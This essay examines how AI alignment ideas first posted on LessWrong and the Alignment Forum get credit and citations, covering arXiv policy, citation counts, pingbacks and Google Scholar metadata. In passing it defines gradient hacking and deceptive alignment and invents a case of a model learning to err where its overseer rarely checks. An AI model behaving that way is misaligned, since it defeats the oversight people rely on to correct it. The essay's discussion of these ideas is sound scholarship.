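# Credit, priority and citation of informally published AI alignment ideas

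## How alignment ideas are published and how research credit works

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The field developed partly outside universities, and many of its ideas first appeared in public as forum posts, blog essays or comments. In its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team behind the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, gave newcomers a reading list with four entries: *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, *Iterated Amplification* by Paul Christiano, *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo. All four were series of posts rather than textbooks.

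An informal publication is a public, dated text, such as a forum post, that appears outside journals, conferences and preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before or without peer review). This complicates credit, because a journal article has named authors, a list of earlier work and the approval of reviewers, while a forum post may have only a name or pseudonym. Whether the post cites earlier work depends on the author's habits, and usually no reviewer has approved its argument.

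### Where the work appears

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog essays on rationality, and it has since become a main venue for writing on AI risk. Anyone may open an account, under a real name or a pseudonym. Moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before either goes live, and the lead moderator warns in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that newcomers writing about AI face a particularly high standard. Moderators also check whether the writer knows the earlier literature, though mostly the forum's own, and may turn a submission down and point its author to older material. After that, readers judge posts by voting them up or down. The votes add up to a public score called "karma", and users whose contributions have attracted more upvotes have votes that count for more.

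The moderators show rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that people can check their decisions. If an author's first post is rejected, the missing name makes the public copy a poor basis for claiming the idea later.

The AI Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong, whose team runs it on the same software and database, and everything posted on it also appears on LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, replacing an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015. As of 2021, it had some 50 to 100 members, all of them researchers at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or their collaborators. Members could post without review and, like journal editors, could promote other people's LessWrong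 posts to the Forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership.

Everyone else could submit posts to a queue, and the administrators promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The post appeared on LessWrong in the meantime and stayed there even if it was rejected, so the author still had a public record of when it was published, though without the Forum's audience.

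The Forum's founders thought this would serve the field better than a journal. They argued in the FAQ that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review, suited a young field, and they hoped the Forum would become its archive and library. The comparison with peer review seems generous, since readers can vote on a post without finishing it. The rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would raise with a colleague at a workshop belonged on the Forum. Many posts are deliberately unfinished, and authors can rewrite them after publication. The EA Forum screens even less, as its moderators check a new user's first post or comment and then approve later ones automatically.

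arXiv, a preprint server that opened in 1991, is where machine learning researchers usually release a paper first. Its moderators check that a submission belongs in its subject section and looks like research. They do not judge whether it is correct. arXiv gives each paper a permanent number, dates every version and keeps the old versions readable, which makes for a much firmer record than an editable web page.

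Posting to arXiv for the first time has become harder. Until January 2026, as Jones (2026) reported, a first-time submitter needed only an email address at a university or similar institution. Since 21 January, an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them. Independent researchers without such an address generally needed an endorser already, so the change mostly affects students and academics. The endorser should know the submitter or see the paper, but vouches only that the paper fits the subject, so endorsement is not peer review. For someone who works alone, finding an endorser may be the hardest part of posting.

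A second restriction matters more for alignment. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Plenty of alignment writing has no experiments and argues for a research direction or sorts possible failures into types, so a moderator could well class it as a position paper or a review. Some authors had been posting such papers to arXiv to get a DOI, a permanent code that still leads to a document if its web address changes. Stanford Libraries responded by offering Stanford authors its own repository for this purpose.

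These rules respond to a rise in submissions. arXiv received more than 30,000 in March 2026, over twice the 2020 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now face a one-year ban. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before they can submit it to arXiv.

In machine learning, conferences play the role that journals play in most sciences. Anyone may submit a paper to the largest conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Several reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers reject most papers. Accepted papers appear in the published proceedings, and hiring committees look for these papers. Each conference also has its own rules on prior art, the earlier public work that authors should know and cite.

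Only staff and their collaborators can write for the blogs of laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Colleagues check the posts under whatever procedure the company has. The posts attract readers, but they sit on the company's own site, where the company can revise them or take them down.

### Four kinds of credit

A citation is a reference in one work to another, precise enough for a reader to find it. Priority is recognition for being the first to make an idea or result public; having thought of it earlier in private does not count. An acknowledgement is a note thanking a person, usually at the end of a paper or post. Authorship means having one's name on the work itself, which implies a substantial contribution and responsibility for its contents. Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, an AI agent may be a coauthor of a post, but in nearly all cases the primary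 author must be a human who vouches for the result.

Priority, citation and authorship often go to different people. The first person to post an idea may go uncited because later authors never saw the post. Someone else may be cited for explaining the idea most clearly. A colleague who suggested the decisive experiment may only be thanked, while the people who ran it are listed as authors.

### One idea, from a shared document to a conference

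In an invented example, Mara, a programmer with no research job, notices that a model trained on an overseer's ratings might learn to make its mistakes where the overseer rarely checks. She calls this "blind-spot drift". In March she writes four pages about it in a shared document and sends the link to nine people. One of them, Tomas, suggests in a margin comment that she could train the same model under two overseers who check different things and see whether the mistakes move.

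Nothing is public yet, so nobody has priority. Mara now has nine potential witnesses. Tomas's contribution may turn out to be the most useful of all, but he made it in a margin that no outsider will see. If one of the nine mentions the idea over lunch at a laboratory, people there can repeat it without crediting Mara or Tomas.

In June Mara publishes a post on LessWrong and thanks Tomas in the last line. This gives her a public date for the idea, and a member soon promotes the post to the Alignment Forum. A pseudonymous commenter works out a simple condition under which the drift must occur. The comment has its own date and link, but people who cite the post will probably not cite the comment. Posting early protects Mara against someone else posting first, but it also gives every reader the idea and the experiment to run. She considers a preprint as well, but she knows no endorser, and without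 results her text might count as a position paper.

By October a university group has run the test, and it works. The group could invite Mara to be an author. It could cite her in the related-work section, which compares the paper with earlier work and so states what is new. It could also thank her for helpful discussions, or leave her out, perhaps because nobody in the group had read her post. If the group cites her in one sentence of its preprint but renames the effect "overseer-conditional error" to suit its notation, the citation is correct, but people looking for the phenomenon will search for the new name and find the preprint rather than her post.

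When the university group submits its paper to a conference, the authors remove the acknowledgements to keep the review anonymous, and they may forget to restore them after acceptance. A reviewer asks for a comparison with three published papers, so the authors move the sentence about Mara's post to an appendix to make room. The next twenty papers on the subject cite the conference version because it has been reviewed and contains the evidence. None of these authors has done anything unusual. The university group deserves credit for the result, which Mara never had. She still has priority for the idea, but people will recognize this only if they look for where the idea first appeared.

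### Why researchers care who was first

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why Mara might mind. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he tried to explain why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who was first when their profession prizes modesty.

Merton held that the institutional purpose of science is to extend certified knowledge. Four norms serve that purpose, as *The reward system of science* summarises them: universalism (claims are judged regardless of who makes them), communism (findings belong to everyone), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Because findings belong to everyone, a scientist who publishes gives up control of the result, and anyone may use it without payment or permission. The scientist keeps the recognition for having produced it, which on Merton's account is the reward for making it public. If other people routinely collect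 that recognition, scientists have less reason to publish and more reason to withhold their results. Merton also noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined priority disputes indignantly. He inferred that the disputes were about a norm of the institution and not only about vanity.

In *Ownership Rights in Science*, a commentary that starts from Merton's paper, Garfield called the chance of acclaim for a breakthrough a powerful motivation for many scientists. He seems right to say "many", and he had reason to know how they compete because he created the citation index that made it possible to count such recognition.

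Merton's account of scientific recognition fits the alignment forums only in part. In his account, scientists earn recognition by adding to certified knowledge, but a forum post is public without being certified. Many of the field's disputes over credit are about whether such a post deserves full recognition, partial recognition, or none until somebody has tested the idea. The Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known people and institutions to get more credit for comparable work, is a further complication.

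Many forum writers would object that the goal is to spread true ideas, above all to the people who build AI systems, and that an author who worries about credit has lost sight of it. This view has merit. The Alignment Forum's founders gave averting catastrophe from AI as their foremost reason for building the site, and if that is the aim, an idea that a large laboratory adopts without attribution has succeeded. Competition for priority also does harm, because it tempts people to withhold half-formed ideas or to rush out incomplete notes to stake a claim.

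Novelty may be overrated, too. According to the lead moderator in the LessWrong guide, Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that the essays from which the site grew were 60% standard positions, 25% ideas that a reader could find elsewhere with some hard looking, and 15% original. Few readers would say that only the original part was worth writing. Yudkowsky thought people might have seen more new ideas than were there because of the essays' lively tone, though he also counted the selection and arrangement as a kind of originality.

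Credit is useful regardless of anyone's vanity because it tells readers whom to ask, fund and hire. Mara knows which versions of her idea she tried and dropped, so a laboratory that wants to build on it could save weeks by writing to her. If the laboratory finds only the names of the university group, it will write to them instead. A grantmaker choosing between two applicants has the same problem. If every researcher were a perfect altruist, nobody would need recognition as a reward and Merton's argument would lose its force, but readers would still want to know who is likely to have the next good idea.

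The forums already rely on this assumption. Alignment Forum administrators offer membership to people whose posts existing members keep promoting, and LessWrong gives heavier votes to users whose earlier contributions readers liked. Both practices depend on knowing who contributed what. The reply is weaker when a second group understands an idea as well as its originator and has taken it further, because readers then lose little by sending their questions and money to that group. They lose much more when the originator is unknown and has several more ideas of the same quality, because the missing name may be why nobody ever asks for those ideas.

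## When academic papers cite forum posts

Academic papers on alignment cite forum posts, and a few rely on them heavily. What the poster gains depends on why a paper cites the post. It may do so to credit the person who had an idea first, support a claim of its own, send readers to a discussion, or identify a view it criticises. Only the first of these purposes bears on priority, but citation counts don't distinguish between them.

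One recent paper has examples of each. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI systems do a growing share of the research on aligning their own successors. They argue that such systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone, because much of this research is hard for people to check.

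One paper that mentions gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, cites a 2019 LessWrong post by the researcher Evan Hubinger, and its reference list describes the post as the "canonical coinage" of the term. Few authors credit an origin so explicitly. To support its claim that alignment lacks the safe feedback by which other sciences correct their mistakes, the paper also cites a short note that Charlie Griffin posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026.

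The paper cites two forum posts on correlated uncertainty in a footnote, one by Paul Christiano and one by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Hubinger. Ten studies that share a hidden assumption can all be wrong together, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. This problem is a large part of the paper's argument, yet the paper says only that the posts "discussed" it, which leaves open whether the idea came from them.

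They based the plan they criticise on proposals such as a LessWrong post by Joshua Clymer, an essay on Joe Carlsmith's website and an entry in Jan Leike's newsletter. None of the three appeared in a journal or on a preprint server. If the authors had cited only reviewed sources, they could not have told readers where to find these versions of the plan.

Most of the references in a paper have little to do with where its main idea came from. For *PST-Bench* (2024), a dataset for tracing the sources of papers, annotators marked the references that had inspired each paper. Most papers had only one such reference, and about 10% had more than three. The dataset excludes sources that a paper doesn't cite, but it suggests that a post can appear in many reference lists without being the source of any paper's main idea.

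### How often papers cite posts

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often machine learning papers cite forum posts, but there are counts of how often forum posts cite papers. *A Tale of Two Communities* (2024) reports that over 30% of academic references on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are to AI research.

For lack of better data, the table below tallies the reference lists of three papers. One is the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Of the other two, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) criticizes the idea that anyone can solve alignment once and for all, and *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the field's literature. Three papers are not a representative sample, and the tally includes only the first 25 entries in Großmann's list.

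| Paper | Entries counted | Forum posts | Preprints | Reviewed papers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowkis and colleagues | 35 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Großmann | 25 | 0 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 54 | 10 | 11 | 33 with "other" | – |

A paper listed only with an arXiv address counts as a preprint here, even if a conference later accepted it. The 15 other works in Bowkis and colleagues' reference list include ten blog posts and essays by laboratories, research organisations and individuals. Together with the forum posts, that makes 15 informal publications, against 11 preprints and four journal articles, so the lack of peer review did little to keep Bowkis and colleagues from citing a work.

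Counting links to forum posts misses ideas that appeared in forum posts but are cited through papers. The first 25 entries in Großmann's alphabetical reference list, from Abdelnabi to Dafoe, include no forum posts. But for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping a different aim, Großmann cites a 2024 conference paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, and a post with the same title was among the most-linked on LessWrong in 2022. Großmann and the AI Security Institute group also both cite a 2018 preprint on Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it) that grew out of a forum post.

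The five forum posts that Bowkis and colleagues cite came mostly from people they knew. Irving is one of the paper's four co-authors, who thank Hubinger and Clymer for review and discussion, and Griffin for contributing substantially to the core content. Christiano, who wrote the fifth post, wrote another paper on the list with Irving. This is unsurprising in a small field, and there is nothing improper about it. But if authors mostly cite posts by people they talk to, then Mara, the programmer in the invented example, has a problem that writing a better post would not solve. One paper cannot show whether the pattern is general.

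Griffin's case also shows what a short post can add. The paper thanks Griffin and Martin Soto in the same sentence for the same thing, and neither is an author. But because Griffin had posted a note on the subject, Griffin also appears in the reference list, with a date and a link, while Soto appears only in the acknowledgements.

A citation can also fail to credit the author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a 2022 post by Ngo on outer and inner misalignment, but its reference list gives the author as "Alignment Forum". The next entry, a preprint, names all six authors. The forums' lack of citation tools may be partly to blame. The reference leads to the right page, but a reader can't tell from the list who wrote the post.

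### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

Acquaintance is probably not the only reason some papers cite posts and others don't. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022 that the forum and arXiv carried different kinds of alignment research, so authors in some subfields had many more posts to cite.

The researchers collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They fed the title and abstract of each into SPECTER, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A standard algorithm then grouped the texts by how close their numbers were. The researchers chose five groups because more would have improved the fit only slightly. To name the groups, they skimmed the contents and looked at who had written the most in each.

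Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, and tool alignment with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. Value alignment is about working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it. AI governance covers the politics and economics of advanced AI. The fifth group, alignment foundations, consists of attempts to find the right basic concepts. Most of this work appeared on the Alignment Forum, while applied work tended to go to arXiv. According to the researchers, the foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work. Its output was also the most unevenly distributed among authors, and it was largely disconnected from applied research on agents and tools.

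In the researchers' first dataset, publications on the forum were growing rapidly, but those on arXiv seemed to have declined in recent years. The researchers suspected their sources, since many of the bibliographies they had started from dated from 2020 or earlier. So they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from papers that alignment papers merely cite, ran it on arXiv's AI section, and added everything that scored above 75%. With those papers included, arXiv publications were growing rapidly too. Anyone who relies on an old reading list to find out what a field has produced can miss the most recent work in the same way.

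The study compares what texts are about, not how often papers cite posts, so "disconnected" here means that the texts differ. Some of that difference may be stylistic, and the researchers named formatting differences between posts and papers as a source of bias. The data are also four years old. But the finding fits Mara's case, where the conjecture went to a forum and the experiment to a preprint server. When theory and experiments appear in different places, someone has to read both to connect them.

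Kirchner and colleagues published their results on both the forum and arXiv. In the forum version, they asked people who used the dataset to cite the arXiv manuscript. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a broad survey of AI research, adopted the five groups and credited Kirchner and colleagues by name.

### Credit inside the forum

On LessWrong, authors usually credit each other with a link. The site records incoming links, which it calls pingbacks. In 2023, one user queried the database and published the results as *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, hoping to help the site's annual review find "potential hidden gems" that people had quietly built on.

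Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, had the most incoming links of any post from 2022, with 159. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous janus, was second with 128. The figures also show how far links can diverge from karma:

| Post from 2022 | Karma | Incoming links | Links from other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky) | 870 | 159 | 157 |
| *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano) | 862 | 28 | 28 |
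| *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (lc) | 647 | 17 | 17 |
| *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger) | 101 | 48 | 35 |
| *Notes on Resolve* (David Gross) | 9 | 28 | 0 |

Christiano's post, largely a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, got almost the same karma but less than a fifth as many links. Hubinger's post got modest karma but was linked nearly three times as often as lc's, which had over six times as much karma. Karma mostly reflects how many readers liked a post, and perhaps how many saw it. Links are closer to a record of use, so they resemble citations more than karma does, and they have the same weaknesses. For example, people link to posts they think are wrong, and *AGI Ruin* got plenty of disagreement.

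Forum writers also link to their own posts. Twelve posts in Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI are among the hundred or so most-linked, but only 56 of their 247 incoming links came from other authors. All 28 links to *Notes on Resolve* were Gross's own. When a commenter pointed out that the ranking would look quite different without self-citations, the compiler agreed to separate them but defended counting them, arguing that a popular follow-up reflects well on the post it builds on. That seems right for finding useful posts, but it is less convincing for measuring recognition, since the follow-up may be popular for other reasons.

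The compiler also added up the karma of the linking posts, so a link from a well-liked post counted for more. Another commenter proposed something like PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to. Both refinements would favour authors whom popular writers already read.

In the annual review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, write assessments of them and vote. This gives a striking but mistaken post some time to lose its appeal. Users nominated 339 posts from 2022, up from 291 for the year before (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*). *AGI Ruin* led the first round of voting. Christiano's reply came fourth with only 28 links, while *A central AI alignment problem*, which ranked third by links with 97, was not in the top seven. So the voters were judging something other than how often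 people had linked to a post.

The review has some advantages over peer review at a conference. Many more people take part, they can see how a post has held up, and anyone can read their reviews. But nobody has to check the whole argument, and the author doesn't have to fix anything. A post can do very well on the forum without a single academic citation, and an outsider is unlikely to know how to judge 48 incoming links or a high ranking in the review.

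### Must authors cite unreviewed work?

A researcher who finds a relevant forum post might argue that there is no need to cite it because nobody has reviewed it. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To cite a work is to vouch for it as a contribution to knowledge.
2. Authors should vouch only for work that independent experts have checked.
3. Peer review is how independent experts check work.
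4. Nobody has peer-reviewed a forum post.
5. Authors therefore need not cite forum posts, and perhaps should not.

The fourth premise is true of nearly all posts. *Interpreting "altmetrics"* (2015), on how to understand social media mentions of research, likewise lists the lack of "gatekeeping and quality control" as one difference between blogs and academic work. The third premise is a simplification, because reviewers miss errors and forum commenters sometimes catch them. But peer review at least ensures that somebody was asked to look for them.

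The second premise is sensible when authors use a work as evidence. Software engineering researchers have had this dispute over blog posts by working programmers. *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (2021), which includes a survey of 44 researchers, started from the concerns that some researchers object to such evidence and that its quality is hard to assure. It produced a preliminary checklist for judging posts. That seems better than a ban, since a careful experiment and an idle guess may appear on the same forum page.

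The problem is that the first premise fits only one of the four uses of a citation. Bowkis and colleagues don't vouch for Clymer's plan, since most of their paper explains what could go wrong with plans of that kind. They can also credit Hubinger with the term "gradient hacking" without believing that any model will ever hack its gradients. They only have to be right that he coined it, which the date on his post can establish without a reviewer.

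Some forum posts report experiments and include the code. The logit lens, a technique for reading a language model's intermediate predictions, first appeared in such a post. Researchers who want to rely on a post's numbers should rerun the experiment or tell readers that nobody has reviewed it. If they rerun it and get the same result, they no longer need the post as evidence, but they still have to cite it in their related-work section. Otherwise they would be presenting as new something that another person had already done. The earlier result has priority even without review, though review might have made it more credible.

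It is harder to decide whether to cite a post that contains only a conjecture. Such a post cannot support a claim, so the case for citing it depends entirely on what it anticipated. Mara's post described where a model's mistakes would go and how to test for it, and a paper that runs the test should mention her. A post warning that models might misbehave when nobody is watching anticipates so much of the field that no particular paper has reason to cite it. Conjectures are often easy to make, and most of the credit often belongs to whoever does the work, but mentioning a conjecture in the related-work section doesn't take away any of the experimenters' credit for their experiment.

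Preprints are as unreviewed as forum posts, so premise four applies equally to them and the argument proves too much. By this reasoning, Großmann had no duty to cite most of the 16 preprints among those first 25 references, and perhaps should not have cited them. Hardly anyone in machine learning believes this. Researchers who cite preprints but not posts need a different reason. They can reasonably say that arXiv keeps a more reliable record than a forum does, and that a preprint usually describes the method properly. These are good reasons to cite the preprint when an idea exists in both forms, but they don't justify ignoring an idea that exists only as a post.

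Some researchers do apply the rule consistently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review (a survey with fixed rules about what to include), leaves out both preprints and forum posts. It acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of AI safety research and that such work often appears first on arXiv. The rule is defensible for a survey that others should be able to repeat, but it would be a mistake to use the survey to determine who had an idea first, since it may well exclude the first version.

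A better argument for leaving posts out is that nobody can read them all. Authors already struggle to keep up with preprints, and a forum post may have a joke for a title and no abstract. Karma, incoming links and the annual review could narrow the search, since even an impatient researcher could skim the titles of 339 nominated posts. But an obscure post like Mara's would probably not be among them, and it seems unfair to blame authors for missing it. Once a reviewer or reader has sent them the link, however, they no longer have to search, and adding the reference takes a few minutes.

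## Indexing, identifiers and archiving of forum posts

Authors usually have to search to find a post they don't already know about, unless someone sends them the link. Many academics use Google Scholar, which covers scholarly writing and counts citations. Whether a forum post appears there depends more on the page's code than on the post's quality.

A post is findable if a search for its subject brings it up, and citable if a reader can write a complete reference to it. It is permanent if that reference still leads to the text years later, and unchanged if the text is still what the citing author read. People who ask forums for "citation support" tend to mean several of these. A typical LessWrong post is citable, since it has a title, an author, a date and a URL, but it may be hard to find in Google Scholar, and its author can rewrite it at any time.

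### How Google Scholar finds and counts a work

Google Scholar indexes articles entirely by software. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, crawlers first follow the links on a site and fetch its articles. Every article should be within ten plain links of the homepage, and a site with thousands of papers should list them by date. JavaScript menus make articles harder to find.

The site must also "consist primarily of scholarly articles", which for Google Scholar include technical reports, drafts and preprints but not news, book reviews or editorials. LessWrong would probably fail if Google applied this rule strictly, because it also carries fiction, event notices and advice on how to live. The Alignment Forum comes much closer to meeting it. Visitors must be able to see the full text or the whole abstract without signing in or closing a pop-up, and forum posts meet this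 requirement because they are open to everyone.

Next, the software works out what each article is called, who wrote it and when. It does this most reliably from citation metadata, machine-readable tags in the page's source code that ordinary readers never see. Google Scholar requires three of them. For Mara's post on blind-spot drift, they might look like this:

```html
<meta name="citation_title" content="Blind-spot drift">
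<meta name="citation_author" content="Lind, Mara">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2025/6/12">
```

If the title, author or year tag is missing, Google Scholar's software ignores the other tags and infers the details from the page layout. It takes the largest text at the top of the page as the title and looks for the authors in slightly smaller text beside it. When the largest text is the name of the website, every article on the site can be indexed under that name. Google Scholar often treats documents with the same title as duplicates, so most of the articles may disappear from the index.

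The software then looks in each work for a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", splits the list below it into entries and tries to match each entry to a work in its index. Wrong metadata can also make this matching fail. If Google Scholar has recorded Mara's post under the wrong title, she may lose a citation even when the reference to her post is correct. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar has not found online, Google Scholar may list that work as an entry marked "[CITATION]", with no link to any text, as Monperrus explains in *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*.

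Google Scholar also expects formal references in a list, without commentary, and the links in forum posts don't fit that format. Even if Google Scholar indexed every post on LessWrong, most of the 157 links from other authors to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* would probably add nothing to its citation count.

Google Scholar groups the versions of a work, such as a preprint and the later journal article, and adds up their citations. It makes the publisher's full text the main version if it can read it. According to Monperrus, the software groups versions whose content is very similar. An author who turns a chatty post into a formal paper may therefore have two records, each with part of the citations. Citation count is an important factor in search ranking, according to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, so a work that loses citations to bad matching also becomes harder to find.

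Monperrus warns that much of this is guesswork and that the official guidelines don't seem to match what Google has built. For example, he has seen plenty of indexed pages without abstracts. Following the guidelines improves a forum's chances of being indexed but doesn't guarantee it, and posts from forums that ignore them are sometimes indexed anyway.

### The forums ask for citation tools

During LessWrong's review of posts from 2018, a user asked what it would take for other institutions to be able to cite the best ones. The user named two possible goals, getting the posts accepted as sources by Wikipedia and by Google Scholar.

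Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays on his site, gwern.net, thought Google Scholar was the easier of the two, because an automated search engine can't be as picky as Wikipedia's editors. He had added the tags to his site only the week before and didn't yet know whether they would work. As for Wikipedia, he pointed out that anyone can post on LessWrong, so a text could never count as reliable just because it appeared there. He advised getting good pieces into a peer-reviewed venue (almost any would do) and treating the post as a preprint.

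Other users reported partial success. Google Scholar had already indexed the Alignment Forum version of one person's post, though it listed no citations. Another user recommended PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers whose entries automatically appear in Google Scholar. In that user's experience, listing a piece there increased its visibility but not its citations.

Google Scholar has indexed some EA Forum posts without any effort by the forum to be included. In November 2022, *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* (Slattery, 2022) reported that a search for behavioural science had turned up forum posts, several under the wrong titles. The errors suggest that the software was guessing titles from the page layout. The pseudonymous DAOMaxi, who worked in search engine optimisation, counted about 48 pages from the forum. That figure is rough because Google Scholar estimates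 such counts from a small part of its index, and it advises against using them to measure coverage.

One academic in the thread said the listings existed because people like him had cited EA Forum posts in papers and Google had followed the references. DAOMaxi thought Google Scholar also counted ordinary web links as citations. This is probably wrong, because Google Scholar's published guidelines describe only reference lists.

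JP Addison, a developer of the EA Forum, had code for the tags ready. He worried that Google might treat the tags as spam, since most of the forum's content wasn't academic, and he noted that many users didn't use their real names. DAOMaxi was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore any tags it didn't want, but had no source for this other than ten years' experience in the field. Addison said he was willing to deploy the code on that advice, though he would have liked more evidence.

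In January 2023 a LessWrong user asked for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to give readers a ready-made reference for each page, as is done on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Such references are normally in BibTeX, a text format that the typesetting software LaTeX uses to build reference lists. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, replied that BibTeX would be easy to add but only mildly useful. He thought it would be much more useful if Google Scholar and the services that count citations could also read the posts, but he had no idea how to arrange that.

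By then Branwen could tell him, because his tags had worked. He had copied them from sites by the scientist Michael Nielsen that he knew were in Google Scholar. His template automatically fills in each page's title, author, date and full-text address, and includes some tags for social media previews. He wasn't sure which tags were necessary. Monperrus lists the full-text tag among those that Google Scholar doesn't officially support, so the pages were probably indexed mainly because of the three required tags.

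Branwen also maintains his records by hand, merging entries that Google Scholar has wrongly split and checking each new result for "gwern" to see who has used his datasets. A forum could generate tags for all its authors at once, but few people who have written only one post would keep up this maintenance.

In a later LessWrong thread, another request for a citation tool came up. The user who made it argued that the lack of one was partly why reports for policymakers neglected forum research, but conceded that most posts on AI weren't fit for such reports anyway. This seems to overrate the tool, since anyone can type a title, author, date and link in a minute or two. A policy analyst who leaves out a post has more likely never seen it or doesn't trust it.

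A maintainer of the site answered that a citation tool and a PDF export would fit in the menu on each post, and that he would review and accept the code if somebody else wrote it. He was unsure whether posts also needed DOIs. The reply was that a title, a link and the authors would be enough, although the authors might appear under their usernames. Nobody offered to write the code.

There is little sign that anyone has written it since. In 2026 LessWrong published instructions for AI agents reading the site. The instructions list addresses for posts, comments, user pages and searches, but none for a citation, a BibTeX entry or a PDF. The web page could still have a citation button that the instructions omit, and they don't cover Google Scholar's tags.

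The EA Forum used to run on ForumMagnum, the same software as LessWrong, so code for one forum could serve the other. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* describes the software as a medium built for long-form, reasoned discussion. The EA Forum has since moved to a new program, and any tags in the old one would have to move with it. Features can get lost in the move. A user commenting on *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* reported that the option to copy a post to LessWrong had stopped working.

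Other sites have the same gap. *How to add Google Scholar citation meta tags to posts* is a question from an open-access journal that publishes its papers as posts on Discourse, a widely used forum program. The answer was that the journal would need a custom plugin. Amit Patel, whose site Red Blob Games explains programming techniques, found in 2026 that every paper citing his pages used a different format. He added a citation link, BibTeX and the Google Scholar tags to selected pages, though he didn't expect Google Scholar to list them. Since one person could do this for his own site, the main obstacle on LessWrong is probably that nobody has made it a priority.

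### Does it matter whether Google Scholar lists a post?

One participant in an EA Forum discussion of academic publishing claimed that almost nobody searches academic databases and that even researchers mostly use ordinary Google. If so, the absence of forum posts from Google Scholar matters little, because ordinary search engines find them well enough.

A researcher who had spent several years finding and summarising evidence for government and industry disagreed. The researcher had searched academic databases for this work, and the reports largely left out unpublished literature. As far as the researcher could recall, none had included a forum post, and colleagues seemed to work the same way. The researcher worried that important decision makers were overlooking careful work on the forums.

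This is one person's recollection, but the systematic review *AI Safety for Everyone* excluded forum posts too. The two participants may also have been thinking of different tasks. Someone curious about gradient hacking will find Hubinger's post by searching Google for the term, whereas a systematic reviewer has to decide in advance which databases to search and what kinds of document to accept.

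Tags would help only with the choice of database. A reviewer whose rules exclude unreviewed work will leave the post out even when Google Scholar lists it first. The researcher suggested an experiment in which policymakers, or people like them, would judge the same content as a preprint and as a forum post. That would show how much the format matters, apart from how hard the text is to find.

AI agents may make the question less important. LessWrong's 2026 interface lets them search the site and read posts and comments in Markdown, a plain-text format that software handles more easily than a web page. An agent looking for prior art could go through dozens of posts that its user would never open. But it would still have to search LessWrong in the first place, and use the right terms. A search for "overseer-conditional error" could easily miss Mara's post.

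The same instructions cover how agents should review a user's draft. By default, an agent should consider whether the draft omits existing arguments or research so relevant that the omission would be a major oversight. It should also open each source an argument relies on and check that the draft represents it correctly. Journals ask their reviewers to do much the same. Agents may not do this well, but a LessWrong author can now get this check before publishing, when adding a reference is easiest.

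### DOIs and archives

Links fail when a site closes, changes its addresses or loses its domain name. An owner who moves a site can set up redirects, which send readers from each old address to the new one. Google Scholar asks for this and warns against redirecting everyone to the homepage, where they would have to search again. Redirects work only while somebody keeps the old domain registered and its server running.

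A DOI is a code that lets a reference identify a document without relying on its web address. A publisher registers the code with an agency such as Crossref, along with the title, the authors, the date and the current web address. A reader who follows the DOI reaches a central service, which looks up the address and forwards them. When the document moves, the publisher corrects one record and every old reference works again. The DOI doesn't store the text, so if the publisher disappears and nobody has kept a copy, readers can no longer use it to reach the document.

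Crossref wanted DOIs for its own blog. Its members must keep their content available for persistent linking, so the posts had to survive even if Crossref's website went offline. Crossref's *Scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* describes how the job began to look like a sizeable project and how staff turned to an existing service, Rogue Scholar.

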